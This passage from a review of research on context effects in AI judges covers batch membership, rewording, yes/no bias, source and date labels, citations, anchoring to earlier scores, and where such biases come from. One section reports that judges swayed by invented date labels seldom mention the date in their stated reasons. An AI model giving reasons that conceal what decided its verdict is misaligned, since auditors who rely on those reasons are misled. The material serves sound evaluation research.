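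Moving harmful comments and student answers to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about them, such as whether an answer passed. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items changed fewer decisions, by 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions when the batches changed. The scores separated items people had labelled positive from those labelled negative about as well as before. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so a test of overall accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

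### Separating order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes three things about an item's surroundings: the order of its neighbours, its own slot and its membership, meaning which other items share the prompt. Xie and Alanwar compared four kinds of change to separate them:

| Change to the batch | Order of neighbours | Slot | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the item's slot, shuffle the others | new | same | same |
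| Shuffle the whole batch | new | new | same |
| Keep the item's slot, bring in new neighbours | new | same | new |
| Make a new random batch | new | new | new |

Half the expected flip rate equals the average variance that the changed factors cause in the decision, so the researchers could isolate a factor's contribution by subtraction. A new random batch differs from a shuffled batch only in membership, so any extra variance it causes is the contribution of membership. Likewise, comparing a new random batch with new neighbours around the same slot gives the contribution of the slot.

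Converting the flip rates into variation in an underlying score, with a threshold that separates the two decisions, made it possible to compare tasks. Most of the variation between batches came from order and slot. In runs where every batch was judged in nine orders, which answers were in a batch alone accounted for 11% to 22% of the variation between batches.

A developer can shuffle a batch several times and take a majority vote, but every shuffled version contains the same items, so voting can't remove the effect of which items are in the batch. Voting across five orders left 60% to 69% of the flips, and voting across nine left 52% to 60%.

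It may seem odd that such a small contribution from membership leaves so many flips. The reason is that flips grow with roughly the square root of the variation, because many items lie close to the threshold. If the threshold is in the middle of the scale, a context that contributes 1% of the variation in scores changes 4.5% of decisions, and one that contributes 10% changes 14.4%. Suppose membership causes 15% of the variation between batches. Averaging the scores over nine orders leaves all of this and a ninth of the rest:

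0.15 + 0.85/9 ≈ 0.24.

The square root is 0.49, so about half of the flips remain. A majority vote does slightly worse than averaging scores because it doesn't use how far each score was from the threshold. Accounting for this difference brings the estimate close to the measured range.

Batching also shifted some verdicts in a consistent direction. Even a majority vote over 15 random batches disagreed with the single-item verdicts in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. The two methods apply somewhat different standards, but both matched the human labels about equally well, so the disagreement doesn't show that the single-item verdicts were right. The shift may have a human parallel, since people also judge items relative to the range of items they have seen, as the psychologist Allen Parducci argued in 1965.

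The effect was much smaller for star ratings, where new batches changed 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions. Most reviews were clearly positive or negative, so few were near the threshold. For ambiguous items, Xie and Alanwar recommend one item per prompt. Storing the model's processing of the shared instructions and reusing it for each item recovers most of the savings from batching.

### How one verdict affects the next

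When a model judges a batch of items, it writes its verdicts one after another, so each can influence those that follow. Shuffling the other items changed only 4.0% of decisions about the item in the first slot, which the model judges before it has written any verdict. In the other slots tested, shuffling changed 9.9% to 11.8% of decisions.

Xie and Alanwar also edited the prompts partway through to test whether the model's earlier verdicts and the texts of the other items influenced its later decisions. Both evidently did, since replacing the verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of the later decisions, and replacing the texts changed 9% to 26%.

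These experiments measure how often decisions change, not whether a harsh verdict makes the next one more lenient. That pattern would look like sequential contrast, in which something average seems better after something poor.

People sometimes show this pattern for a different reason. Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that people who make a series of decisions, including asylum judges and loan officers, are slightly less likely to approve a case after approving the previous one. This streak avoidance depends on the previous verdict, whereas contrast depends on the quality of the previous item. Editing the verdict without changing the text, as Xie and Alanwar did, could distinguish the two effects in a model.

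The way researchers choose the items can also make acceptances more common after a rejection. If a series contains exactly seven good items and three bad ones in random order, a perfectly accurate judge will accept 78% of the items that follow a rejection and 67% of those that follow an acceptance. After a bad item, a larger share of the remaining items is good. For a test to be convincing, researchers have to draw each item independently or correct for this effect.

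Xie and Alanwar also cite an experiment in which models rated the relevance of a fixed document after seeing relevant or irrelevant ones, and the ratings showed contrast. In other experiments they cite, models carried earlier decisions forward or favoured the most recent labels among the examples in their prompt, which is the opposite of avoiding streaks. Judging items in sequence therefore affects AI verdicts, but the evidence for a specifically human kind of contrast is mixed.

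## Experiments that change the wording or the labels

Researchers use "framing" for three different changes to a judge's prompt. For example, when an AI judge is grading an explanation of a tax rule, we could ask whether the explanation is wrong instead of whether it is right, say that an expert wrote it, or mention that an earlier judge gave it 2 out of 5.

Only changing the wording tests for a framing effect in the strict sense, because it gives the judge no new facts. A judge that answers yes to "Is this explanation right?" should answer no to "Is this explanation wrong?" The only good reason to answer inconsistently is that the wording of a real question can be a hint, since someone who asks whether an explanation is wrong may already suspect an error.

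The line about the expert adds weak information. A judge can reasonably react to it if experts tend to write better explanations and the judge can't check everything itself. An earlier score can be stronger evidence if it came from a competent judge of the same text. But developers who ask for a second opinion usually want an independent one. If the second judge moves towards the first score and the developer averages the two, the first judge's opinion counts twice.

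### Rewording the instruction

The most direct test is to give a judge the same item under two equivalent instructions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this with 25 judges and 880 items. In one task, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other asked whether it was "accurate". The other tasks were rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, picking the more relevant of two passages, and picking the better of two answers.

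Judges sometimes contradict themselves even on identical prompts, so every judge saw each wording twice. The cost of rewording is then

cost = agreement on repeats − agreement between wordings.

If a judge gives the same verdict on 97% of repeats and 91% of rewordings, for example, rewording lowers its agreement by 6 percentage points. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for a practically meaningful effect. Agreement fell most on the coherence ratings, by about three times as much as on the next most affected task. A five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement, but coherence still had the largest drop when the researchers collapsed the scale to two values. Within a single model family, model size did not predict stability.

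This shows that verdicts depend on wording, but not that any given wording pushes them in a particular direction, as the wording of the disease problem does with people's choices.

### Questions that suggest an answer

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, tested whether wording pushes models' answers in a particular direction, using arithmetic problems with known correct answers. Each of the 300 problems described two people who spent time or money on something. The model had to classify the second person's total as more than, less than or equal to the first's. Some prompts were neutral, some included a direct question about whether the total was "more", "less" or "equal", and some included a remark, for example that one person often spends more.

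The researchers counted how often a model gave each answer when that answer was wrong. "More" was wrong for 213 of the problems, so a model that said "more" on 71 of those would have a 33% error rate for that answer.

Prompts with the word "more" led to more wrong answers of "more", and prompts with "equal" raised wrong answers of "equal" from almost none to as many as 94%. The wording also affected GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the most capable of the six models, though less than it affected the small ones. Writing out the reasoning helped, especially in free text. Answers to the neutral prompt were also biased, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly answering "more" in 26% of the possible cases and the smallest Qwen model in 93%.

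A remark about someone's habits adds a weak hint, so it changes more than the wording, although the numbers in the problem make the hint irrelevant. The direct questions are a cleaner test, and they also shifted the errors.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) separates rewording from added premises more carefully. In one legal case, the correct category was "courts" and a tempting wrong one was "consumer". The model had to say whether the case belonged under "courts", then whether it was true that it did not, and then answer the same two questions about "consumer". The correct answers are yes, no, no and yes, so a model that always agrees gets half right. In the paper's example, the model said yes to all four. Other versions added a premise that drew attention to part of the case, such as the user's annoyance at a shop that had closed.

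The nine open models often had good average accuracy, but they got almost no case right in every version. Ordinary scattered errors could produce this result. Each case had about 63 yes-or-no versions on average, and a model with a 95% chance of getting each one right independently would get all 63 right only 4% of the time. Only a comparison between wordings can therefore show a framing effect.

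Wording also affects how biased a model appears, but the direction of the effect can differ between benchmarks. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, asked eight small open models questions about two people from different social groups, without giving enough information to answer them. On average, the models' bias towards the stereotype was about twice as large when the question was negatively worded. But on another benchmark, where requests invited the model to endorse a stereotype, all eight models gave more harmful replies when the wording was positive. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, gave harmful replies to 8.8% of positively worded requests and 3.5% of negatively worded ones.

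Some of these pairs are only loosely equivalent. Lim and colleagues treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as the same stereotype, but one could be true without the other. Their remedy has the model consider the opposite wording, write guidelines for itself and revise its answer. It reduced the gap between wordings by 92% on the first benchmark. Existing debiasing methods often lowered average bias without closing the gap.

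### Asking both whether something is good and whether it is bad

A judge that approves of something should answer yes when we ask whether it approves and no when we ask whether it opposes. The closest experiments to this test use moral choices and legal texts instead of graded answers, but one of them includes human participants.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) cites a framing effect of 45% in models and 5% in people. The figures come from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), Cheung and colleagues rewrote moral dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and compared the models with 474 people. The models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rephrasing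 could reverse their advice, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues noted that GPT-4o was an exception.

The study therefore measured a lean towards "no" in moral advice. The two percentages come from Kapetanovic and colleagues' summary; Dolan reports the contrast without them. The 5% figure can't describe human framing effects in general, since rewording the disease problem moved students' choices by 50 points. People's choices seem to shift much more when gains are reworded as losses than when "yes" and "no" trade places.

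Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked what the lean towards "no" consists of. Ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google faced 20 moral dilemmas, with questions about whether they approved or opposed. Let p(yes) be the probability that a model endorses an action when doing so requires the answer "yes", and p(no) the probability when it requires "no". Then

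stance = p(yes) + p(no) − 1

pull = p(yes) − p(no).

Stance and pull both run from −1 to 1. A model might endorse the action 30% of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes" and 90% of the time when it means answering "no". Its stance would be 0.2, which is mild support for the action, and its pull would be −0.6, which is a strong lean towards answering "no".

"No" usually comes second in the instruction to answer yes or no, so part of the pull could be a position effect. Testing both orders separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull, −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. Huang cautions that some of the planned data for this estimate were missing. With reasoning, the pull moved 0.70 closer to zero.

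A model with a small pull can still be inconsistent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had a pull of only −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and balanced their order and meaning, the model showed a preference of +0.42 for whichever verdict affirmed the question. When the replies are "yes" and "no", the word "yes" always affirms the question, so a preference against the word can cancel a preference for affirming. A judge with this preference for affirming, replying with neutral letters, would tend to agree that an answer is good when asked if it is good, and that the same answer is bad when asked if it is bad.

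As with position effects, the inconsistency was greatest where the model was nearly undecided. Huang avoided it by letting the models state their decisions in their own words and having two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The resulting stances agreed well with those from separate numerical ratings.

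But a lean towards "no" isn't universal. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) put 3,394 English questions about legal texts to five models, with one version asking whether they agreed with a claim and another whether they disagreed. Braun concludes that models favour "no" in both cases, whereas people lean towards agreement by about 10%. The published counts don't support the conclusion about models well. A consistent model would say yes to exactly one question in each pair, so half of its answers would be yes. Four of the models said yes between 60% and 65% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time.

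Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing how often each model answered "no" with how often it rejected the claim when a neutral question named both options. But answering "no" to "do you disagree?" accepts the claim, so a consistent model would answer "no" as often as it accepts the claim in the neutral version. All five models answered "no" less often than that. On this pair of questions, then, four of the five leaned the same way as people. The neutral question always listed the accepting option first, so a position effect may have inflated its acceptance rate, but the comparison between the "agree" and "disagree" questions doesn't depend on that rate.

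### Why average scores can stay steady

The largest comparison of judge designs seems much more reassuring. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) combined ten models, four rating scales and three levels of detail in the prompt into 120 judges. Each rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and 500 for toxicity, and groups of 10 to 15 people rated the same sentences. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average ratings differed from people's by only 0.11 points, and just 7% of designs were off by more than 0.3.

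Errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. On toxicity, 83% of the designs were more than half a point off the human rating of a typical sentence. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because zero suggests "neutral" instead of the middle of the range.

In another task, 60 judge designs saw a question, a model's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether the model was right. All 60 agreed on 429 of the 600 items, and their average accuracy was 96.5%. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the judges' own majority verdict as the truth for 553 items. More detailed prompts hardly changed accuracy, but the share of a judge's errors that came from passing wrong answers, rather than failing correct ones, fell by 28.9 percentage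 points. Equally accurate judges can therefore differ in how lenient they are.

The results are compatible with the studies of rewording. A judge that has the correct answer is hard to sway. A longer prompt with examples gives the judge new guidance, so a change in its verdicts may be an improvement. The comparison shows that a judge's average can be trustworthy on clear items even when its verdict on a particular item is not.

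### Labels on the answers

Labels are different from rewording because a judge could have a good reason to use them. If the text of two answers suggests odds of 3 to 2 in favour of A, and the label on A independently makes it three times as likely to be the better one, the odds should become

3/2 × 3 = 4.5,

which is a probability of 82%. The important word is "independently". An expert's explanation is usually better because it is more accurate or clearer, and a judge that has read it has already taken much of this into account. The label should matter most when the text reveals little. People seem to behave roughly like this. According to research summarised in *Human or machine?*, a study of how people edit translations, labels change judgements of identical content, and most strongly when the content itself is uninformative.

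Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented labels to pairs of answers, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. Six judges, all now superseded, compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories, and gave a short reason for each verdict. The table shows the results when one answer was dated 1950 and the other 2025. The shift is how much more often, in percentage points, the first answer won with the newer date than with the older one.

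| Judge | Shift, explanations | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift, stories | Reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

A recent date is weak evidence that a factual explanation is up to date, and it is almost no evidence of a story's quality. These five judges reacted less to dates on stories than to dates on factual explanations, which suggests that they used the label partly as evidence. But a shift of 31 points on stories is hard to justify, and the sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71.

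Labels about authorship had smaller effects. The judges preferred answers labelled as human to those labelled as coming from a language model, and preferred both to answers of unknown origin. On explanations, GPT-4o's shift was 6 points. An "expert" label helped more than a "human" one. (A judge can also be told that it wrote an answer itself, which matters mainly when models oversee their own work.)

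The judges rarely disclosed any of this in their written reasons. A judge doesn't need to mention the date every time, because on many pairs it would have picked the same answer regardless of the date. But if swapping the dates moves the result by 30 points, the date must have decided at least 30% of the pairs, and GPT-4o never mentioned it. Gemma often mentioned dates when it compared explanations, but never when it compared stories. Someone who audited these judges by reading their reasons would have missed most of the effect.

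Source labels also matter when a model assesses a single text. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics, varying the stated source. The models mostly agreed with one another when no author was named, but their assessments shifted systematically when one was. Kapetanovic and colleagues also cite *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), which tested people and models and found that authority swayed both. So there is some direct evidence that this kind of label shifts human and AI judgments at least in the same direction.

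### Citations and the cost of ignoring them

Citations are harder to classify because they can be decoration or part of an answer's quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source titles, citation markers and similar features to answers without changing their substance. Judges could choose either version or call a tie, which was the right verdict. On 200 pairs from a question-answering dataset, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length didn't explain the preference. Source labels alone had a strong effect, and evidence text alone had a weaker one.

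When the version with citations won, nearly all of the judges' written reasons did mention sources or citations, often describing the answer as better supported or easier to verify. A citation, unlike a date, probably looks like a respectable reason to prefer an answer, so the judge can present it as a merit. Someone reading these reasons would learn that citations mattered, but not that the two answers were otherwise the same.

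Zhao and colleagues then tried five prompts, from one that simply asked for a preference to one that told the judge to ignore citations and call a tie if the answers were equally correct. The stricter prompts worked in one sense. In pairs where the plain answer was slightly more specific, GPT-5.5 had chosen the cited answer 50.5% of the time, and this fell to zero. (The original preference wasn't clearly wrong, since both human annotators had preferred the plain answer in only one of those 100 pairs.)

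The stricter prompts stopped the judges from rewarding citations, but also made them miss real differences in quality. This happened in a harder set of 100 pairs, where both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the plain one gave a complete chain of evidence and the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs. The judges increasingly called ties as the prompts became stricter, and some did so even before the strictest version. When one answer was wrong, they still chose correctly at least 93% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this problem.

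Splitting the work into two steps avoided most of the effect of citation style. A model first rewrites both answers as plain records that keep the reasoning and any gaps but drop the citation style, then compares the records. With this method, the model chose the better plain answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases, but each comparison required a second call to the model.

### Showing the judge an earlier score

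An earlier score can pull a later judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% and those who saw 65 guessed 45%, although the wheel's number had no bearing on the answer.

Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight judges score 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5. In one condition, the judge saw only the text and the grading instructions. In another, a note described the text as a revision. In the anchored condition, the note also gave an attempt number and a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4. Each text was the same in every condition. The table compares the anchored condition with the condition without a note.

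| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passing, points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in score was statistically reliable for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, and the increases in the last two rows of the right-hand column could be due to chance. Code-review scores fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, perhaps because a judge can check code more objectively.

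It is less certain that this is anchoring in the human sense. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so judges may have marked the text down simply because it had already failed. If the number itself affects the judgement, a score of 1.0 should lower it more than a score of 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's probability of awarding a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero whatever the earlier score, which fits a reaction to the failure. But on one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27, which fits anchoring. A control with an irrelevant number in the same place could help to separate the two explanations, as the wheel of fortune did for people.

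Some reaction would be reasonable, because the judge couldn't know that the scores were random. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that human raters can even benefit from seeing earlier scores when their own are noisy. They didn't give people these texts, so their results don't show whether the AI effect is larger or smaller than the human one.

The harm is clearer with real data, where seeing an earlier wrong label made GPT-4.1 more likely to repeat the mistake. A company's classifier had sorted 441 marketing messages into three categories, and people had supplied the correct labels. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's 222 errors when it judged the messages without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it saw the wrong label. Merely describing the case as a revision made almost no difference (23.0%). For the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers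 showed GPT-4.1 a false earlier label. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and about one in ten of its correct verdicts changed to the false label.

### Warnings and reasoning as remedies

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two common remedies with GPT-4.1. On the summary, asking for a step-by-step analysis before the score increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. When the judge was told to disregard earlier scores, the drop was 0.46 points. This warning stopped the size of the earlier score from mattering, so a test that compared only high and low earlier scores would have made the warning look effective.

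The same warning worked much better on the marketing messages, where a false label no longer reduced accuracy on average (give or take about 5 points). With step-by-step reasoning, a false label still reduced accuracy by 5.5 points, which wasn't reliably different from the original 7.8. One summary and one company's messages aren't enough to tell which result is more typical.

Reasoning had helped with "more" and "less", where working through the sums gives the right answer however the question is worded. No such calculation gives the correct score for a summary, so a judge can easily write an analysis that fits the score it has just seen.

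Warnings also failed in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025), where telling models that the order and labels of the options were random didn't reduce the effect of either. The long warning about decoys in the hiring experiments also did little. When the earlier score isn't needed, leaving it out of the prompt is safer than asking the judge to ignore it.

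## Evidence on where the effects come from

A context effect in an AI judge could come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, including what people have written about their own choices. It could also come from later training on example answers or human preference labels. A third possible source is how the network processes text, in which case the effect would appear even in a model trained without any data on human choices.

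### The same models before and after tuning

Instruction tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example instructions and answers. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, preprint 2023, journal article 2024) tested models from three families before and after instruction tuning. One model, DaVinci-003, had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model trained on human preference labels.

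In the decoy test, the models chose among phones, cars, frying pans or properties described by price and quality. As in the hiring experiment, the score is the change in the target's share when a decoy is added.

| Model | Tuning | Target is the cheaper option | Target is the dearer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | none | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| DaVinci-002 | instructions | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| DaVinci-003 | instructions and human feedback | +0.08 | −0.02 |
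| T5 | none | −0.15 | +0.02 |
| Flan-T5 | instructions | +0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | none | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instructions | −0.03 | +0.24 |

Tuning raised five of the six scores between the first and last model in each family, one of them by a tiny amount. But only three of the six final scores were clearly positive, so the evidence for a human-like decoy effect after tuning is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

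Some of the negative scores have little to do with decoys. The original DaVinci almost always picked the last option. The researchers used every order of the options, so a model that always picks the last one would choose the target half the time without a decoy and a third of the time with one, for a score of −0.17. DaVinci's two scores are almost exactly −0.17. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive option nearly 100% of the time without a decoy, so its score could hardly be above zero.

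The other two biases rose more consistently. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure prize, such as $3,000, over a gamble worth more on average, such as an 80% chance of $4,000. Its scores were between 0.00 and 0.09 before tuning and between 0.17 and 0.67 afterwards. Belief bias means accepting an argument because its conclusion is plausible. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but its conclusion sounds right. For invalid arguments like this one, scores rose from at most 0.05 to between 0.31 and 0.65.

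These results don't show that tuning created the biases. A model that can barely do a task has no stable preferences that a decoy or a plausible conclusion could shift. In the GPT-3 family, belief bias grew as the models became better at logic, so tuning may have exposed a tendency that was already there.

These results also provide little evidence about the role of human preference labels. Flan-T5 was tuned on language tasks with answers, without any human feedback stage, and its score with the cheaper target still rose by 0.35. Only the step from DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003 added human feedback, and OpenAI never published everything that differed between the two models. Itzhak and colleagues left the origin of the biases open.

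### Swapping the tuning data

Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to settle the question with a method they call cross-tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two tuning datasets. Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers had used, contains conversations between users and assistants. Flan, the dataset used to tune Flan-T5, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in the resulting 12 models.

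If the biases come from the tuning data, models with the same data should have similar biases. If they come from pretraining, models with the same base should. Two of the 32 biases, framing and anchoring, resemble effects that researchers have studied in AI judges. These are the average scores over the three seeds, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Base model | Tuning data | Framing | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
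| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Changing the base model shifts the framing score by 0.38 on average, while changing the data shifts it by 0.04. For anchoring, the shifts are about 0.10 and 0.04.

The full set of biases gives a similar but weaker result. The researchers grouped the models by base model or by tuning data and scored how well each grouping fitted, where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means no real grouping. Grouping by base model scored 0.10, by tuning data 0.03 and at random 0.01. The base model matters more than the tuning data, but even its groups are loose. Llama 2 and Mistral models tuned by other developers showed the same pattern.

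One weakness is that the light tuning may have left more of the base model's behaviour intact than full tuning would. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues trained a relatively small number of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. In the original, fully tuned models, the large gap in framing scores between the two bases in the table disappears and the order reverses (0.35 for OLMo and 0.44 for Flan-T5). Their anchoring scores still differ in the same direction as in the table (0.06 and 0.33).

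Chance also affects the scores. Three OLMo models with the same base and the same data, differing only in random seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on preference for the status quo. If a study compares only one model before tuning with one model after, as the 2023 study did, the difference could therefore be due to chance rather than tuning.

Even if pretraining matters most, that doesn't show that human text causes the effects. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike, but they also differ in more than their text. A clean test would pretrain the same network on different texts, which the researchers ruled out as too expensive.

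### Copying what people are said to do

A model could also pick up a bias by copying descriptions of human behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this with GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B, both now superseded. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that they were worth the same but that people preferred one, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

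When the sure amount was also 10, copying people didn't lower the expected value, and 37.5% of the runs copied them, taking the sure amount only when it was in the popular currency. When the sure amount was 5, copying halved the expected value, which reduced the share to 17.0% but didn't eliminate copying.

Following the crowd can be reasonable, since a currency that others prefer may be easier to spend. In a second experiment, the prompts therefore described people choosing 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. That choice is almost no evidence of which currency people like, because anyone would take the larger amount. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o treated the choices as evidence of a preference in every written reply.

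In a third experiment, the models read about people who either avoided or welcomed fair gambles. The models shifted towards the behaviour described, and the size of the sample, 10,583 people or 43, made no detectable difference.

The last experiment used real research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. With no paper to read, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times the weight of gains. That ratio was 1.79 after it read the abstract of an analysis that put the human figure at 1.96, and 1.04 after it read the abstract of a reanalysis that found almost no loss aversion. Qwen moved in the same direction but much less, with ratios of 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the effect comes from following that instruction.

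In all of these experiments, the models copied the bias from the prompt. This makes copying from training data more plausible, since a model that imitates a bias after reading one abstract might also have absorbed it from thousands of textbooks, but the experiments don't test that. There is also some evidence against it. If reading a description were enough to produce the effect, Valkanova and Yordanov's long warning about decoys should have made it stronger, but it didn't. The warning also included advice to resist the effect, which may have cancelled out the influence of the description.

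### How a network can favour a position without a human example

Position effects could come from how language models process text rather than from people. Most language models use causal attention, which means that each word can draw information only from itself and the words before it. Earlier words can therefore influence more of the text than later ones.

The advantage of earlier words grows with each layer of the network. If each layer replaces every word in a three-word prompt with an equal average of itself and the words before it, the last word contains a third of each word after one layer. In the second layer it averages all three again, but the second word is now half made of the first, so the first word counts more than once.

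Real networks also have residual connections, which carry part of each word's representation unchanged to the next layer. These protect the last word's own contribution. The table shows what the last word contains, with and without a residual connection that preserves half of each word at every layer:

| Network | First word | Middle word | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no residual connection | 61% | 28% | 11% |
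| Three layers, no residual connection | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Two layers, half preserved | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Three layers, half preserved | 45% | 25% | 30% |

With residual connections, the middle word has the least influence, although nothing in the example depends on what the words mean.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of the results in the first two rows. Adding layers concentrates influence on the first word. Position encoding, the signal that tells the network where each word is, usually counteracts this by making nearby words count more. The researchers also trained small networks to find a matching item in a list, with the match equally likely to be at any position. The deeper networks still did better when the match came early.

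That theory leaves out residual connections, so it predicts that the first word ends up with all the influence, which doesn't happen in real models. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) added these connections and derived a U-shaped curve, with most influence at the start and end of the prompt. The same curve appeared in Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks with random weights, which can't have inherited it from people because they had not been trained on any text. Qwen2 still showed the broad shape after pretraining.

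In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured how much of its input each layer preserves in ten pretrained models. When predictions ignored residual connections, their average distance from the observed influence was 0.62, where 0 is a perfect match. Using the measurements cut this to 0.09. Assuming that every layer preserves half, as in the table, cut it only to 0.60, so the table shows only the mechanism.

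Training also influences these effects. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start with its first items, while those that had to recall only the last few items remembered the most recent ones best. GPT-2 models that had to do both were worst at recalling the middle items, as people are when they memorise lists. The preference for early items also appeared in an older kind of network that reads in order, but not in T5, which reads the whole list in both directions. This fits with *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023), which found that the advantage of early items was stable across a family of models while the advantage of late ones varied with details of training.

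Salvatore and colleagues' lists contained no human choices to imitate. Similar memory demands were enough to produce a human-looking curve.

### From influence to a verdict

However, even if the first answer has more influence on a judge, the judge may not prefer it, because its errors could count for more as well as its merits. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and finding information in a long text to future work, and choosing between two answers is even further from what they studied.

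Interventions on the judge itself give more direct evidence of where the effects come from. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed existing models so that attention ran in both directions between the two answers, and assigned positions by relevance instead of by order in the prompt. The method needs no retraining, and the verdict is provably the same whichever answer comes first. On pairs that tested reasoning, the original Llama 3 70B was right 87.8% of the time when the better answer came first and 80.3% when it came second. With the change, it was right 87.6% of the time in either order.

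This proves that order affects the verdict only through causal attention and position encoding, but not that they are the original source of the preference. A judge that had learned from people to favour the second answer would also need information about which answer was second, so hiding the order would remove that preference too.

The direction of the preference is hard to explain by architecture alone. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen 1.5 models of six sizes on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one is known to be better:

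| Size (billions of parameters) | Accuracy, better answer first | Accuracy, better answer second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 36.3% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 29.5% | 76.6% |
| 7 | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| 32 | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| 72 | 79.6% | 69.5% |
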